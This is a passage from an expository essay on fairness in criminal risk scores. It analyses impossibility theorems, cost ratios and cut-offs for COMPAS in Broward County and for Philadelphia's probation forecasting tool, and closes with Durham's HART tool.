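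The proof rests on adding up scores. If ten people score 0.3 and the score is calibrated, three of them reoffend, and their scores also add up to three. The same holds at every score, so the scores in a whole group add up to its number of reoffenders. Write x for the average score of non-reoffenders and y for the average score of reoffenders. Per person in the group, this means that

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

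The balance conditions require the average score of non-reoffenders, x, to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of reoffenders, y. But under calibration, each base rate gives a different line on a graph of x against y, and two such lines meet only where x = 0 and y = 1. At that point prediction is perfect, because every non-reoffender scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1. If prediction is imperfect, at least one of the conditions fails. For example, if Black and white reoffenders in Broward both averaged 0.60, a calibrated score would have to average 0.42 for Black non-reoffenders and 0.26 for white non-reoffenders.

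The two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction, are of little use to a court. When base rates are equal, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three conditions, but it does not distinguish between defendants. Whether a more informative score can also meet them depends on the data. Perfect prediction would require the available information to determine whether each defendant will be arrested again, but the COMPAS label was right for 65 per cent of people.

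COMPAS scores are ranks, so this strict version of calibration does not apply to them directly. Smola and Smola proved a similar result that requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. If that holds, base rates differ, and the scores have the same distribution in both groups among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders, then prediction must again be perfect. They also considered requiring the same overall distribution of scores in both groups, so that any cut-off flags the same share of each. When base rates differ, no calibrated score can meet this requirement, and a score with equal error rates can meet it only if it carries no information about reoffending.

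These results hold whether or not the score uses race. They also apply to probability estimates made by people, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. A county that dropped COMPAS and asked its judges to estimate risk would face the same conflict.

### How much tolerance removes the conflict

An agency might accept differences of a few percentage points instead of exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if a score meets their three conditions to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other or prediction is within f(ε) of perfect, where f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). For an imperfect score and base rates 12 points apart, as in Broward, ε must be at least about 0.012. The score therefore cannot meet the conditions to within 1 per cent, but the formula leaves open whether it could meet them to within 5 per cent.

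Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, were more hopeful. They used a computer to count the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV, in whole percentage points, that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in two groups at once. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 when the measures had to match exactly between the groups to 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. With a 5-point margin, they found many solutions when the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and the most when both were near 50 per cent. Broward's base rates, 51 and 39 per cent, are 12 points apart and both fairly near 50.

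Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and American census data, but not COMPAS. For each dataset, they asked whether a set of people of a given size could be selected so that the three measures roughly matched across groups, with 30 per cent of the selections being errors. At least one size worked in all but 3 of the 32 combinations of outcome and group. But the computer used the true outcomes to make each selection, so the experiment shows that a fair set of people exists but doesn't show that anyone could pick it out in advance. They leave finding a model that could do so to later work.

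A margin in percentage points is also easy to meet when a tool flags few people. Suppose Broward used a strict cut-off that missed 70 per cent of reoffenders in both groups, with a PPV of 72 per cent in both. By the identity, the false positive rates would be 12.4 per cent for Black defendants and 7.6 per cent for white defendants. The gap is under 5 points, so all three measures pass. Yet Black defendants who did not reoffend would still be 1.63 times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labelled higher risk. Among people labelled low risk, 46 per cent of Black defendants and 33 per cent of white defendants would reoffend, a gap of 13 points on a measure the test does not include.

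Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, provide a way to count all four gaps together. They multiply each gap by a weight that depends on how many people it concerns and how evenly they are divided between the groups. They proved that the weighted gaps add up to a fixed total:

total = mean squared error × (group's share of reoffenders − group's share of non-reoffenders)

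Here the mean squared error is the average squared difference between the outcome, 0 or 1, and the overall reoffending rate of people with the same label. In ProPublica's file it is 0.226 for Black and white defendants combined. Black defendants were 66.3 per cent of the reoffenders and 54.7 per cent of the non-reoffenders, a difference of 0.116, so the total is 0.226 × 0.116, or about 0.026. The total has no natural unit, but its parts can be compared. About 56 per cent of it comes from the gaps in error rates and 44 per cent from the gaps in the reoffending rates of people with the same label.

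Northpointe's preferred measures were thus less equal than they looked, and the differences had a large effect on the error rates. Suppose that in both groups 62 per cent of people labelled higher risk and 32 per cent of those labelled low risk had reoffended, as in the two groups combined. To match the actual base rates, COMPAS would then have had to label 65 per cent of Black defendants and 25 per cent of white defendants higher risk. The false positive rates would have been 51 and 16 per cent, a gap of 35 points. The gap ProPublica reported was 21 points, because the actual reoffending rates differed between the groups by 4 points among people labelled higher risk and 6 points among those labelled low risk.

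The same total implies that, for any label with Broward's overall reoffending rates, at least one of the four gaps must exceed 8 points, so a 5-point margin on all four is impossible at COMPAS's level of accuracy. A wider margin on PPV alone would be enough to equalise the error rates. Chouldechova mapped the error rates available for Black defendants if their PPV could differ from that of white defendants by up to 5, 10 or 12.5 points, and found a large range even at the smaller margins. For both of their error rates to match those of white defendants exactly, PPV must differ by 11 points, which only the 12.5-point margin allows.

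A more accurate tool would need less tolerance, because the total shrinks in proportion to the mean squared error. Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data by training their own models with more and more of the available information, and the total fell as the models improved. When they applied standard methods for reducing unfairness, a smaller gap on one measure tended to come with a larger gap on another, and the total often grew because the models became less accurate. A low total doesn't prove that every gap is small, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the sum.

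*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) treats the measures as quantities to trade against each other. It offers a method for adjusting a model towards a particular balance, which the decision-maker still has to choose.

### What the mathematics leaves undecided

The theorems do not favour Northpointe over ProPublica. When base rates differ, equal predictive values entail some gap in error rates, as Northpointe said, but equal error rates also entail a gap in predictive values. The algebra does not make either gap more acceptable than the other. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend how to resolve the conflict, and Elzayn and Goldin call their identity descriptive rather than normative.

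The theorems also do not justify every gap in error rates, however large. The actual false positive rates depended on where ProPublica placed the cut-off, how accurate COMPAS was and the use of one cut-off for everyone, all of which an agency could change. After proving that some imbalance was unavoidable under predictive parity, Chouldechova examined how it could lead to unequal penalties.

The base rates are inputs to the identity, which holds exactly even if reoffending was measured badly. It therefore cannot show that 51 and 39 per cent were the true rates of reoffending.

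Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a way to choose between the measures when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. A designer could keep the score calibrated and balance it only for the people exposed to the more harmful error. That means equal average scores across groups for people who do not reoffend if wrongful detention is the greater harm, or for people who do reoffend if missing them is.

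## How the cost of each error determines the cut-off

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest choosing between the measures by asking which error does more harm, but this works only if someone can say roughly how much more. In decision theory, that judgement is expressed as a cost ratio, R, which is used to set the cut-off. R is the cost of one false negative divided by the cost of one false positive. If R is 3, missing one reoffender is as bad as wrongly flagging three people. An R below 1 means that wrongly flagging someone is worse than missing a reoffender.

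### From a cost ratio to a threshold

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the action with the lower expected cost. The costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as they are all measured on one scale.

Take a defendant whose probability of reoffending is p. Flagging this person is a mistake if they would not have reoffended, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Not flagging is a mistake if they do reoffend, so its expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

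p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Dividing both sides by C_FP gives pR > 1 − p, which rearranges to

p > 1/(1 + R)

If missing a reoffender is twice as bad as a wrongful flag, the threshold for flagging someone is a one-in-three chance of reoffending. If a wrongful flag is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is three in four. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) gives the same two examples for forecasts of arrest.

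The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so an agency that doubled both would flag the same people. A threshold far below 50 per cent can be rational, even though most of the people just above it will not reoffend. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

When R is 1, the total cost is the number of errors, and the threshold is 50 per cent. Anyone who chooses a cut-off because it gives the fewest errors is treating the two kinds of error as equally bad. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms do this implicitly, because they are designed to maximise accuracy. The 65 per cent accuracy figure for COMPAS in Broward likewise counts a missed reoffender and a wrongly flagged person as one error each.

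Giving equal weight to the two error *rates* is different from giving equal weight to each error. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes minimising a weighted sum of the false negative rate and the false positive rate, so that the ethical choice is visible in the weights. But the two rates have different denominators. In ProPublica's file, one more false negative adds 1/3,251 to the false negative rate, while one more false positive adds 1/3,963 to the false positive rate. Equal weights on the rates for the file as a whole therefore treat a missed reoffender as 1.22 times as bad as a wrongful flag, and the threshold becomes the base rate, 45 per cent. An agency that publishes its weights would also have to say whether they apply to error rates or to individual errors.

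Developers can apply R to a finished score or build it into the model by reweighting past cases in the training data. For a model that uses a 50 per cent threshold, Elkan's formula multiplies the number of non-reoffenders by 1/R, so at R = 2 each of them counts for half. But Elkan argues that this rebalancing has little effect on some standard types of model, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities. This also keeps the estimate of risk separate from the judgement about costs, which a judge can't tell apart in a rebalanced model's score.

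### The cost ratio is not the ratio of errors

If a missed reoffender is twice as bad as a wrongful flag, the right cut-off usually won't produce two false positives for every false negative, because the number of each error also depends on how many people are at each level of risk. Suppose a tool gives 100 people a 60 per cent chance of reoffending and another 100 people a 10 per cent chance. At R = 1, where the two errors are equally bad, the agency flags only the first 100. On average that makes 40 false positives and 10 false negatives, a ratio of four to one. If the low-risk group had 900 people instead, the same R and the same cut-off would produce 90 false negatives, and the ratio would be less than one to two.

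The cost ratio R determines the threshold, but the ratio of false positives to false negatives depends on the risks of everyone assessed, including people far above and below the threshold. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) makes this point about criminal trials. If a wrongful acquittal is a tenth as bad as a wrongful conviction (R = 0.1), jurors should convict only if they are at least 91 per cent certain of guilt. Using that threshold will not in general produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, although many people derive it from Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer.

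For the same reason, we have to look at the people just above and just below the cut-off to find the cost ratio it implies. Hamilton inferred costs from the unequal ratios of errors in Broward, which do not show that cost ratio.

### What the COMPAS cut-offs imply

According to *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020), most justice systems take no explicit position on which error is worse or by how much, and studies that validate risk tools concentrate on the AUC. One such study, of a youth assessment in Hennepin County, Minnesota, did not mention false positives or false negatives. Even when an agency states no cost ratio, its cut-off minimizes the total cost of errors for some range of R, and that range can be calculated afterwards.

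If a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs R, the two-by-two table for Broward gives a total cost of 1,282 + 1,216R for a cut-off of 5. Flagging everybody costs 3,963, because every non-reoffender becomes a false positive, and flagging nobody costs 3,251R. The cut-off of 5 is therefore better than flagging everybody only if R is below 2.2, and better than flagging nobody only if R is above 0.63. Outside these wide limits, the county would do better to ignore the label and flag everybody or nobody.

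Narrower limits require the reoffending rate at each score. The appendix tables in Northpointe's 2016 report give error rates at each possible cut-off, separately for white and Black defendants. Subtracting one row from the next gives the share of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders with a particular score, and the same method works for a whole band. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 8 lowers the share of Black non-reoffenders flagged from 45 to 16 per cent, and the share of Black reoffenders flagged from 72 to about 38 per cent. The medium band therefore holds 29 per cent of the 1,795 Black non-reoffenders, about 520 people, and 34 per cent of the 1,901 Black reoffenders, about 650. Roughly 55 per cent of the band reoffended, close to the 56 per cent that Flores and colleagues reported.

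If an agency minimises cost by flagging people who score 5 but not people who score 4, its threshold must lie between the reoffending rates of those two groups. The next table applies this reasoning to Northpointe's figures, though Northpointe did not calculate cost ratios itself. The ranges are approximate because Northpointe's percentages are rounded and each score covers only a small part of the sample.

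| Cost ratio R | Flag if the chance of reoffending exceeds | People flagged on the general recidivism scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | Nobody |
| About 0.4 to 0.7 | 59–71% | Scores of 8 to 10 |
| About 1.1 to 1.5 | 40–48% | Scores of 5 to 10 |
| 2.6 | 28% | Scores of 2 to 10: 72% of white and 89% of Black defendants |
| 15 | 6% | Everybody |

A cut-off of 5, which ProPublica used, makes sense for an agency that regards a missed reoffender as slightly worse than a wrongful flag. A cut-off of 8 makes sense for one that regards a wrongful flag as about 1.5 to 2.5 times as bad as a missed reoffender. An agency that wanted the fewest errors (R = 1) would put its cut-off between 5 and 8. Northpointe's objection that ProPublica should not have counted medium scores as higher risk was in effect an argument about R, although neither side put it that way.

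The two cut-offs in the Broward sheriff's protocol, 6 for closer contact and 8 for electronic monitoring, can be consistent with each other. Being monitored by mistake is presumably worse than being telephoned by mistake, so R is lower for monitoring and the cut-off should be higher. Nothing suggests that anyone in Broward reasoned this way. The ratio implied by a cut-off is the one that would justify it, and isn't evidence of what anyone believed.

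Small changes in R, the cost of a missed reoffender relative to a wrongful flag, move the cut-off a long way because COMPAS does not produce extreme probabilities. When R is about 0.5, the agency flags three of the ten scores, and at 2.6 it flags nine. Among people scoring 10, 70 per cent of one racial group and 79 per cent of the other reoffended, so an agency that thinks a wrongful flag is ten times as bad as a missed reoffender would never flag anyone. At R = 15, it would flag even people with the lowest score. In both cases the agency makes the same decision for every defendant, whatever their score.

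The implied ratios are also specific to Broward and may not hold elsewhere COMPAS is used. Among people on probation in New York, 64 per cent of those who scored 10 were rearrested, so flagging only that score requires an R of at least 0.56. In Broward, an R of about 0.3 to 0.4 is enough. A state that copies another's cut-off may therefore be weighing the costs differently.

Inflated recidivism rates shift the figures in a similar way, and Northpointe's rates came from the file with the 998 surplus reoffenders that Barenstein later identified. Elkan proved a formula for adjusting probabilities when only the base rate changes, which amounts to multiplying every person's odds of reoffending by the same factor. Removing 998 of 3,251 reoffenders multiplies the odds by about 0.69, assuming those people had the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders, which was nearly true. The implied ratios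 then rise to about 1.6 to 2.2 for a cut-off of 5 and about 0.6 to 1.0 for a cut-off of 8. With the corrected data, someone who uses a cut-off of 5 must think a missed reoffender is roughly twice as bad as a wrongful flag.

### The violence scale

Violent reoffending is much rarer, so the thresholds are very different. In Northpointe's tables for the violence scale, even in the top decile only 14 per cent of people in one racial group and 35 per cent in the other reoffended violently. An agency using R = 1 would therefore flag nobody. To justify flagging a score of 10, it would have to consider missing a violent offender at least 1.9 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone if the rate is 35 per cent, and at least 6.1 times as bad if it is 14 per cent. Any lower cut-off requires a higher ratio.

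Such ratios may well be reasonable, since a missed assault is worse than a missed shoplifting. But an agency that labels people "high risk" of violence relies on that judgement, because most people it labels this way will not commit a violent offence.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) extends the calculation to the lower rates of violent felony rearrest typical before trial, 2 to 5 per cent. It starts from COMPAS data in which 17.3 per cent of people reoffended violently and the positive predictive value was 47 per cent. That 47 per cent is above the rate for even the top decile in Northpointe's tables, so the two analyses must have selected people or counted offences differently. The paper then lowers the base rate while holding the likelihood ratio at 4.3, which means that reoffenders are 4.3 times as likely as non-reoffenders to be flagged.

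| Base rate | Positive predictive value | People detained per offence prevented | R at which detaining the flagged group breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 47% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 18% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 3% | 12% | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 2% | 8% | 12.5 | 11.5 |

The last column follows from the one before it. If an agency detains 5.5 people to prevent one offence, 4.5 of them are false positives, so the offence must be at least 4.5 times as bad as a wrongful detention to justify the detentions. This ratio is an average for everyone flagged, and it would have to be higher to justify detaining the people nearest the cut-off. The projection also assumes that the tool separates reoffenders from others equally well where violence is rarer, which a county would have to check.

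### Utility weights on the Broward data

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) assigns values to the possible outcomes for Broward's defendants and works out the best decisions. It gives a negative value to incarceration and to reoffending after release, and a positive value to release without reoffending. The paper acknowledges that ProPublica's data contain no measure of utility and that there is no uncontroversial function to maximise, so it invents one with an adjustable parameter. Changing the parameter changes the share of each racial group that the best policy would incarcerate, and the paper concludes that the choice of utility function is "not innocuous".

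Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) give a fuller example in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, which Baumann (2025) reprints in a dissertation, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. Instead of using the COMPAS scores, they trained their own model on ProPublica's data to estimate each person's probability of reoffending. Its accuracy was 69 per cent. They then assumed that a judge detains or releases each person, and tried three sets of weights. A correct decision was worth +1 and an error −1, except that one set gave false positives a value of −10 and another gave false negatives that value.

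| Weights | Threshold | Flagged people who reoffended: white / other defendants | Unflagged people who reoffended: white / other defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors −1 | 50% | 65% / 68% | 30% / 34% |
| False positive −10 | 85% | 92% / 92% | 38% / 46% |
| False negative −10 | 15% | 42% / 50% | 11% / 11% |

The effective cost ratio, R, depends on the value of correct decisions as well as the weight of ten on one type of error. In the second case, wrongly detaining someone loses 10 plus the 1 that a correct release would have earned, while wrongly releasing someone loses 1 plus the 1 that a correct detention would have earned. R is therefore 2/11, or 0.18, and the threshold is 11/13, or 85 per cent, rather than the 91 per cent that the weight alone would give. In the third case, where false negatives count ten times as much, R is 5.5 and the threshold is 15 per cent.

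The results also bear on the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. When each false positive is valued at −10, the model satisfies predictive parity, since 92 per cent of flagged people reoffended in each group. When each false negative is valued at −10 instead, the groups' rates differ by eight percentage points. Baumann and colleagues conclude that calling a model fair because it meets such a test is misleading, as it may do so only under a particular set of weights. They add that the pattern depends on how risk is distributed in each group, so another dataset could give a different one. Still, Northpointe's claim of predictive parity for COMPAS concerned the score at certain cut-offs, and therefore a limited range of costs.

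### When the assumptions fail

The threshold 1/(1 + R) rests on the assumptions that all errors of one kind cost the same, that a flag prevents the offence, and that correct decisions cost nothing. None of these is quite true in court, and correcting any one of them can move the cut-off by several points on the COMPAS scale.

The cost of an error differs from case to case. A missed reoffender may have stolen a bicycle or shot someone. A person wrongly jailed for a night may lose some sleep or a job. Elkan uses credit card payments to show how such differences change the cut-off. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2 per cent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance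 of fraud is above 15 per cent, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4 per cent.

For defendants, the equivalent is a separate R for each person. Suppose two people each have a 40 per cent chance of reoffending. If the first person's likely offence is serious enough to make R equal to 3, the threshold is 25 per cent and the judge should flag them. If R is 1 for the second person, the threshold is 50 per cent and the judge should not flag them. No single cut-off on the score gets both decisions right. An average R is good enough only if the seriousness of the errors is unrelated to the score, or if nobody can tell in advance which errors will be serious.

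Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, make the same simplification and say so. They count every violent crime as equally costly and every detention as equally costly, and explain that individual costs are hard to estimate in practice. Their mathematical results would survive without the assumption. The practical advice to use one uniform threshold for everyone would not, because it depends on everyone's errors having the same costs. (Whether thresholds should differ by race for reasons of fairness is a separate question.)

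The assumption about prevention matters most where a flag leads to something milder than jail, which in Broward could be an extra telephone call. If a flag prevents only a share e of the offences that flagged people would otherwise commit, it avoids only that share of the cost of a false negative. The judge should then flag when p × e × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, so the threshold becomes 1/(1 + eR).

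If R is 2.6 and supervision prevents a quarter of offences, eR is 0.65 and the threshold rises from 28 to 61 per cent. The cost ratio that justified flagging every score from 2 upwards now justifies flagging only scores of 8 and above. An agency that uses a cut-off of 5 for this kind of supervision must think a missed reoffender 4.4 to 6 times as bad as a wrongful flag, rather than 1.1 to 1.5 times. If supervision has no effect on offending, no cost ratio can justify it on these grounds.

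Estimating p is also difficult because it should be the chance that someone reoffends if the court does *not* flag them, while the Broward records show what happened after the court had acted on people's scores. If detention or monitoring stopped some high-scoring defendants from reoffending, the recorded rates understate the risk they would have posed otherwise.

The third assumption, that correct decisions have no cost, is hardest to accept for detention. A person in jail loses their liberty, and the county pays for the cell, whether or not that person would have reoffended. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore assign the same cost to every detention. They define the value of a decision rule as the number of violent crimes it prevents minus c times the number of people it detains, where c is the cost of one detention measured in crimes prevented. To maximise this value, a judge should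 detain anyone whose probability of violent crime is at least c. If a crime is as bad as five detentions, c is 0.2 and the threshold is 20 per cent.

With the simpler rule, someone who thought a crime five times as bad as a wrongful detention would set R at 5 and get a threshold of 17 per cent, compared with 20 per cent under the rule that counts a cost for every detention. The gap grows as the two costs approach each other. If a crime is twice as bad as a detention, the thresholds are 33 and 50 per cent. If they are equally bad, the thresholds are 50 and 100 per cent, so the second rule would allow detention only for someone certain to offend.

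The rule 1/(1 + R) gives the correct cut-off in both settings if R compares the *extra* cost of each error over the correct decision for the same person. Detaining a future offender has the cost of one detention, so the extra cost of releasing that person is the cost of the crime minus the cost of the detention. If a crime is as bad as two detentions, the extra cost is one detention and R is 1, not 2. For the COMPAS cut-offs, this adds 1 to each implied ratio. An agency that detains everyone scoring 5 or more must consider a new offence 2.1 to 2.5 times as bad as a detention, and one that detains only those scoring 8 or more must consider it 1.4 to 1.7 times as bad.

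Elkan warns that such mistakes are easy to make, and gives an example from a well-known German credit dataset. In the cost table supplied with the data, lending to someone who defaults costs the bank 5, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and refusing someone who would have defaulted costs nothing. But the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal, so the two should have the same cost. The table includes lost profit as a cost of refusing a good borrower, while the other entries are measured from the bank's starting position. This mistake does not change whom the bank should refuse, which is anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of default. But it makes the totals wrong, and a county would need correct totals to decide whether a detention programme was worth having.

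*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, suggests that even correctly detaining someone (a true positive) may violate their rights, because detention before trial is hard to justify. It adds that detention can badly harm a defendant's family and community, while a missed reoffender puts the public at risk and a defendant who fails to appear obstructs the court. All of these harms belong in the four values used to calculate the threshold.

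The same paper notes that a decision-maker need not simply minimise expected cost. A risk-averse court might give extra weight to the small chance of a very serious crime, which would lower its threshold. Another might give priority to people who are already badly off, or consider what a defendant deserves. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term and systemic effects, such as what repeated detention does to a neighbourhood.

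Some agencies let their capacity determine the cut-off instead of choosing a threshold. A county with 200 electronic monitors will probably give them to the 200 people with the highest scores, whatever R is. The cut-off then depends on how many monitors the county bought and how many people the police arrested that month. The county made its judgement about costs earlier, when it set the budget.

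## Where cost ratios come from

Philadelphia's probation department chose a cost ratio and later found that it lacked the resources to apply it, as Barnes and Hyatt (2012) describe in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*. They built the department's forecasting tool at the University of Pennsylvania, using statistical methods from their colleague Richard Berk. When they asked the department's leaders how much worse it was to miss a future serious offender than to supervise someone too closely, the leaders said ten times, but the published ratio for the final version of the tool is 2.6.

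That smaller number has since served as evidence about COMPAS. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is from 2.6 to "upwards of 15" times worse than a false positive, and uses them to argue against critics who wanted to flag only scores of 8 and above. Based on the Broward figures, an agency would flag nearly everyone at a cost ratio of 2.6 and everyone at 15, so it matters how people arrived at these numbers.

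### A ratio cut to fit a caseload

When the project began, most people on probation met an officer once a month for 10 to 15 minutes. The department's leaders wanted officers to spend more time on people likely to commit serious crimes and much less on the rest, so the tool sorts each new probation case into one of three categories. High Risk is a forecast of a charge for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual offence within two years. Moderate Risk is a forecast of lesser charges only, and Low Risk is a forecast of no charges.

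A false positive here is a case labeled High Risk with no serious charge within two years, even if there was a lesser charge. A false negative is a case labeled Moderate or Low with a serious charge within two years.

The tool is a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees. Each tree divides past cases into smaller and smaller groups, using one fact about the person at a time. One tree in the final version, for example, starts by separating people whose first adult violent offence came before about the age of 26 from everyone else. At each division, the software picks three of the 12 available facts at random and uses whichever best separates the outcomes. It stops dividing a group when all the cases in it had the same outcome or when no further division helps, which can leave groups of only three cases. To forecast a new case, each tree votes for one of the three categories, and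 the category with the most votes becomes the forecast. The software settles ties in favour of the higher-risk category.

The cost ratio affects how the trees are built. One way to include it is the reweighting that Elkan analysed, which gives past serious offenders more weight in the training data, so that more trees vote for High Risk. Barnes and Hyatt had to build a forest and look at its errors to see how a given ratio affected the caseload. They built and discarded at least 30 forests before producing the three that the department used.

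The forest with a ratio of 10 labelled far more cases High Risk than the department could manage. Under the threshold rule from the previous section, a ratio of 10 puts a case in the High Risk category if the chance of a serious charge is above 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. About 10 per cent of the department's cases led to a serious charge, so the leaders' ratio meant giving the most intensive supervision to almost anyone of average risk or above.

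The department had estimated that it could handle at most about 15 per cent of its caseload as High Risk. The researchers later tested the final tool on 15,088 cases from 2001 that they had not used to build it. Serious charges followed in 21 per cent of the High Risk cases and 11 per cent of the Moderate Risk ones. Both figures are above 9 per cent, the threshold implied by a ratio of 10, and the two groups together made up 41 per cent of the cases. Applying that ratio consistently would have required nearly three times as many High Risk places as Philadelphia had.

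The leaders lowered the ratio instead. The 15 per cent limit also affected what the tool predicts. If more than 15 per cent of cases had counted as serious, false negatives would have had to outnumber false positives, which the leaders would not accept. The definition of a serious offence therefore excluded burglary and simple assault, and the forecasts covered two years rather than five.

### How a count of errors became a cost ratio

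Barnes and Hyatt write that the final cost ratio "turned out to be approximately 2.6", but this figure compares the numbers of errors rather than their costs. They calculated it by dividing the tool's 11,700 false positives by its 4,468 false negatives.

In Philadelphia the ratio of errors depended largely on staffing. The tool labelled 18,812 cases High Risk, and 11,580 cases led to a serious charge. When a tool flags more cases than there are offenders, false positives outnumber false negatives by that surplus, here 7,232. With the surplus fixed, the ratio between them depends on accuracy. A worse forest that flagged the same number of cases but caught only half of the serious offenders would have made 13,022 false positives and 5,790 false negatives, a ratio of 2.2. A better forest that caught 80 per cent of them would have had a ratio of 4.1. The supposed cost ratio would have nearly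 doubled because of accuracy alone, even if everyone's view of which error was worse had stayed the same.

Others dropped the distinction when they repeated the figure. The National Institute of Justice, the federal agency that funded the project, reports in its article *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013) that the department "decided on" a ratio at which false negatives were 2.6 times more costly than false positives. Chouldechova cites this article as one of two sources for the range.

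The figure of 15 presumably comes from the other source, a 2013 validation report by the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing. The commission's *Risk Assessment* page lists that report among the research for an instrument that a 2010 state law required. Courts may use the instrument to help decide whether someone needs a more thorough assessment or is suitable for an alternative sentence. A high ratio is easy to defend if a wrongful flag only leads to a fuller report before sentencing, but the same ratio would be a poor guide to whom a county should keep in jail.

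Chouldechova's argument against a cut-off of 8 does not depend on exact numbers. In Broward, a cut-off of 5 gives about one false positive for each false negative, and a cut-off of 2 gives at least eight. An agency that wanted Philadelphia's ratio of errors would therefore set its cut-off at about 3 or 4. That is higher than the cut-off of 2 that a true cost ratio of 2.6 would imply, but well below 8. A more serious difficulty is that Philadelphia's figure is for murder, robbery and similar crimes, while the COMPAS recidivism score predicts any new misdemeanour or felony.

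### What the Philadelphia errors imply

The tool did much worse on the 2001 cases than on the cases used to build it.

| | Cases used to build the tool | Cases from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a new serious charge | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Cases labelled High Risk | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| False positive rate | 11% | 13% |
| False negative rate | 39% | 65% |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 21% |
| False positives per false negative | 2.6 | 2.0 |
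| Lowest cost ratio that justifies the labels | 1.6 | 3.8 |

Barnes and Hyatt suggest that the people in the two samples may have differed. Another possible cause is that more than a third of the people in the data used to build the trees had more than one case there. The researchers estimated accuracy by testing each tree on cases they hadn't used to build it, but they may have built it with another case involving the same person, and perhaps the same later offence.

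Barnes and Hyatt also report that High Risk cases were more than 13 times as likely as the others to lead to a serious charge, and the National Institute of Justice repeats this figure. The figure is a ratio of odds. In the data used to build the model, 37.8 per cent of High Risk cases and 4.4 per cent of the others led to a serious charge, so High Risk cases were 8.6 times as likely to do so. In the 2001 cases, they were about three times as likely.

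The last row of the table compares using the labels with labelling nobody High Risk. In 2001 the tool would have correctly flagged 472 cases and wrongly flagged 1,781. The labels are therefore worth using only if a missed serious offence is at least 3.8 times as bad as a wrongful flag. If the true cost ratio had been 2.6, the tool's errors would have been as bad as 4,064 wrongful flags, compared with 3,510 for labelling nobody High Risk. At the leaders' original ratio of 10, the labels would have been worth using.

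This makes 10 a better guide than 2.6 to how the leaders saw the two errors. The lower figure mostly reflects how many people their officers could supervise. It can be read as a cost, because when places are scarce, giving one to the wrong person keeps it from somebody more dangerous. But that cost depends on the budget and would fall if the department hired more officers.

Across the three versions, the share of the 2001 cases labelled High Risk rose from 12.0 to 14.9 per cent, and the number of false positives per false negative rose from 1.5 to 2.0. The leaders accepted more false positives because each High Risk label took up less of an officer's time than they had feared. Many of the labels went to people whom the department already supervised as High Risk, and on any given day slightly under half of the High Risk group was in jail or prison.

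All of these ratios depend on intensive supervision preventing the offences that the tool correctly forecasts. According to the National Institute of Justice, the project did not examine this. If supervision had prevented a quarter of the serious offences in the High Risk group, a missed offence would have to be about 15 times as bad as a wrongful flag to justify the 2001 labels. By 2012, randomised trials had shown that lighter supervision did not increase offending among Low Risk people, which supports the decision to spend less on them. The trial of High Risk supervision was still running.

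Within eight years, nearly 45 per cent of the High Risk cases from 2001 had led to a serious charge, compared with 14 per cent of the Low Risk cases. Barnes and Hyatt take this to mean that many of the forecasts counted as false positives were wrong only about timing. This is a fair defence of the tool's ability to rank people, but a weaker defence of the extra supervision, since most of these probation terms expired long before the eight years were up and could not have prevented crimes committed after they ended.

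### Durham's preference for cautious errors

Barnes later built a similar tool, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), for Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* dates HART's installation to mid-2016. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, a case study of the tool, describes it as one of the first algorithmic models that a British police force used in its operations. HART gives a forecast when officers bring an arrested person into custody. A custody officer then decides whether to charge the suspect, grant bail, or divert the case away from the courts.

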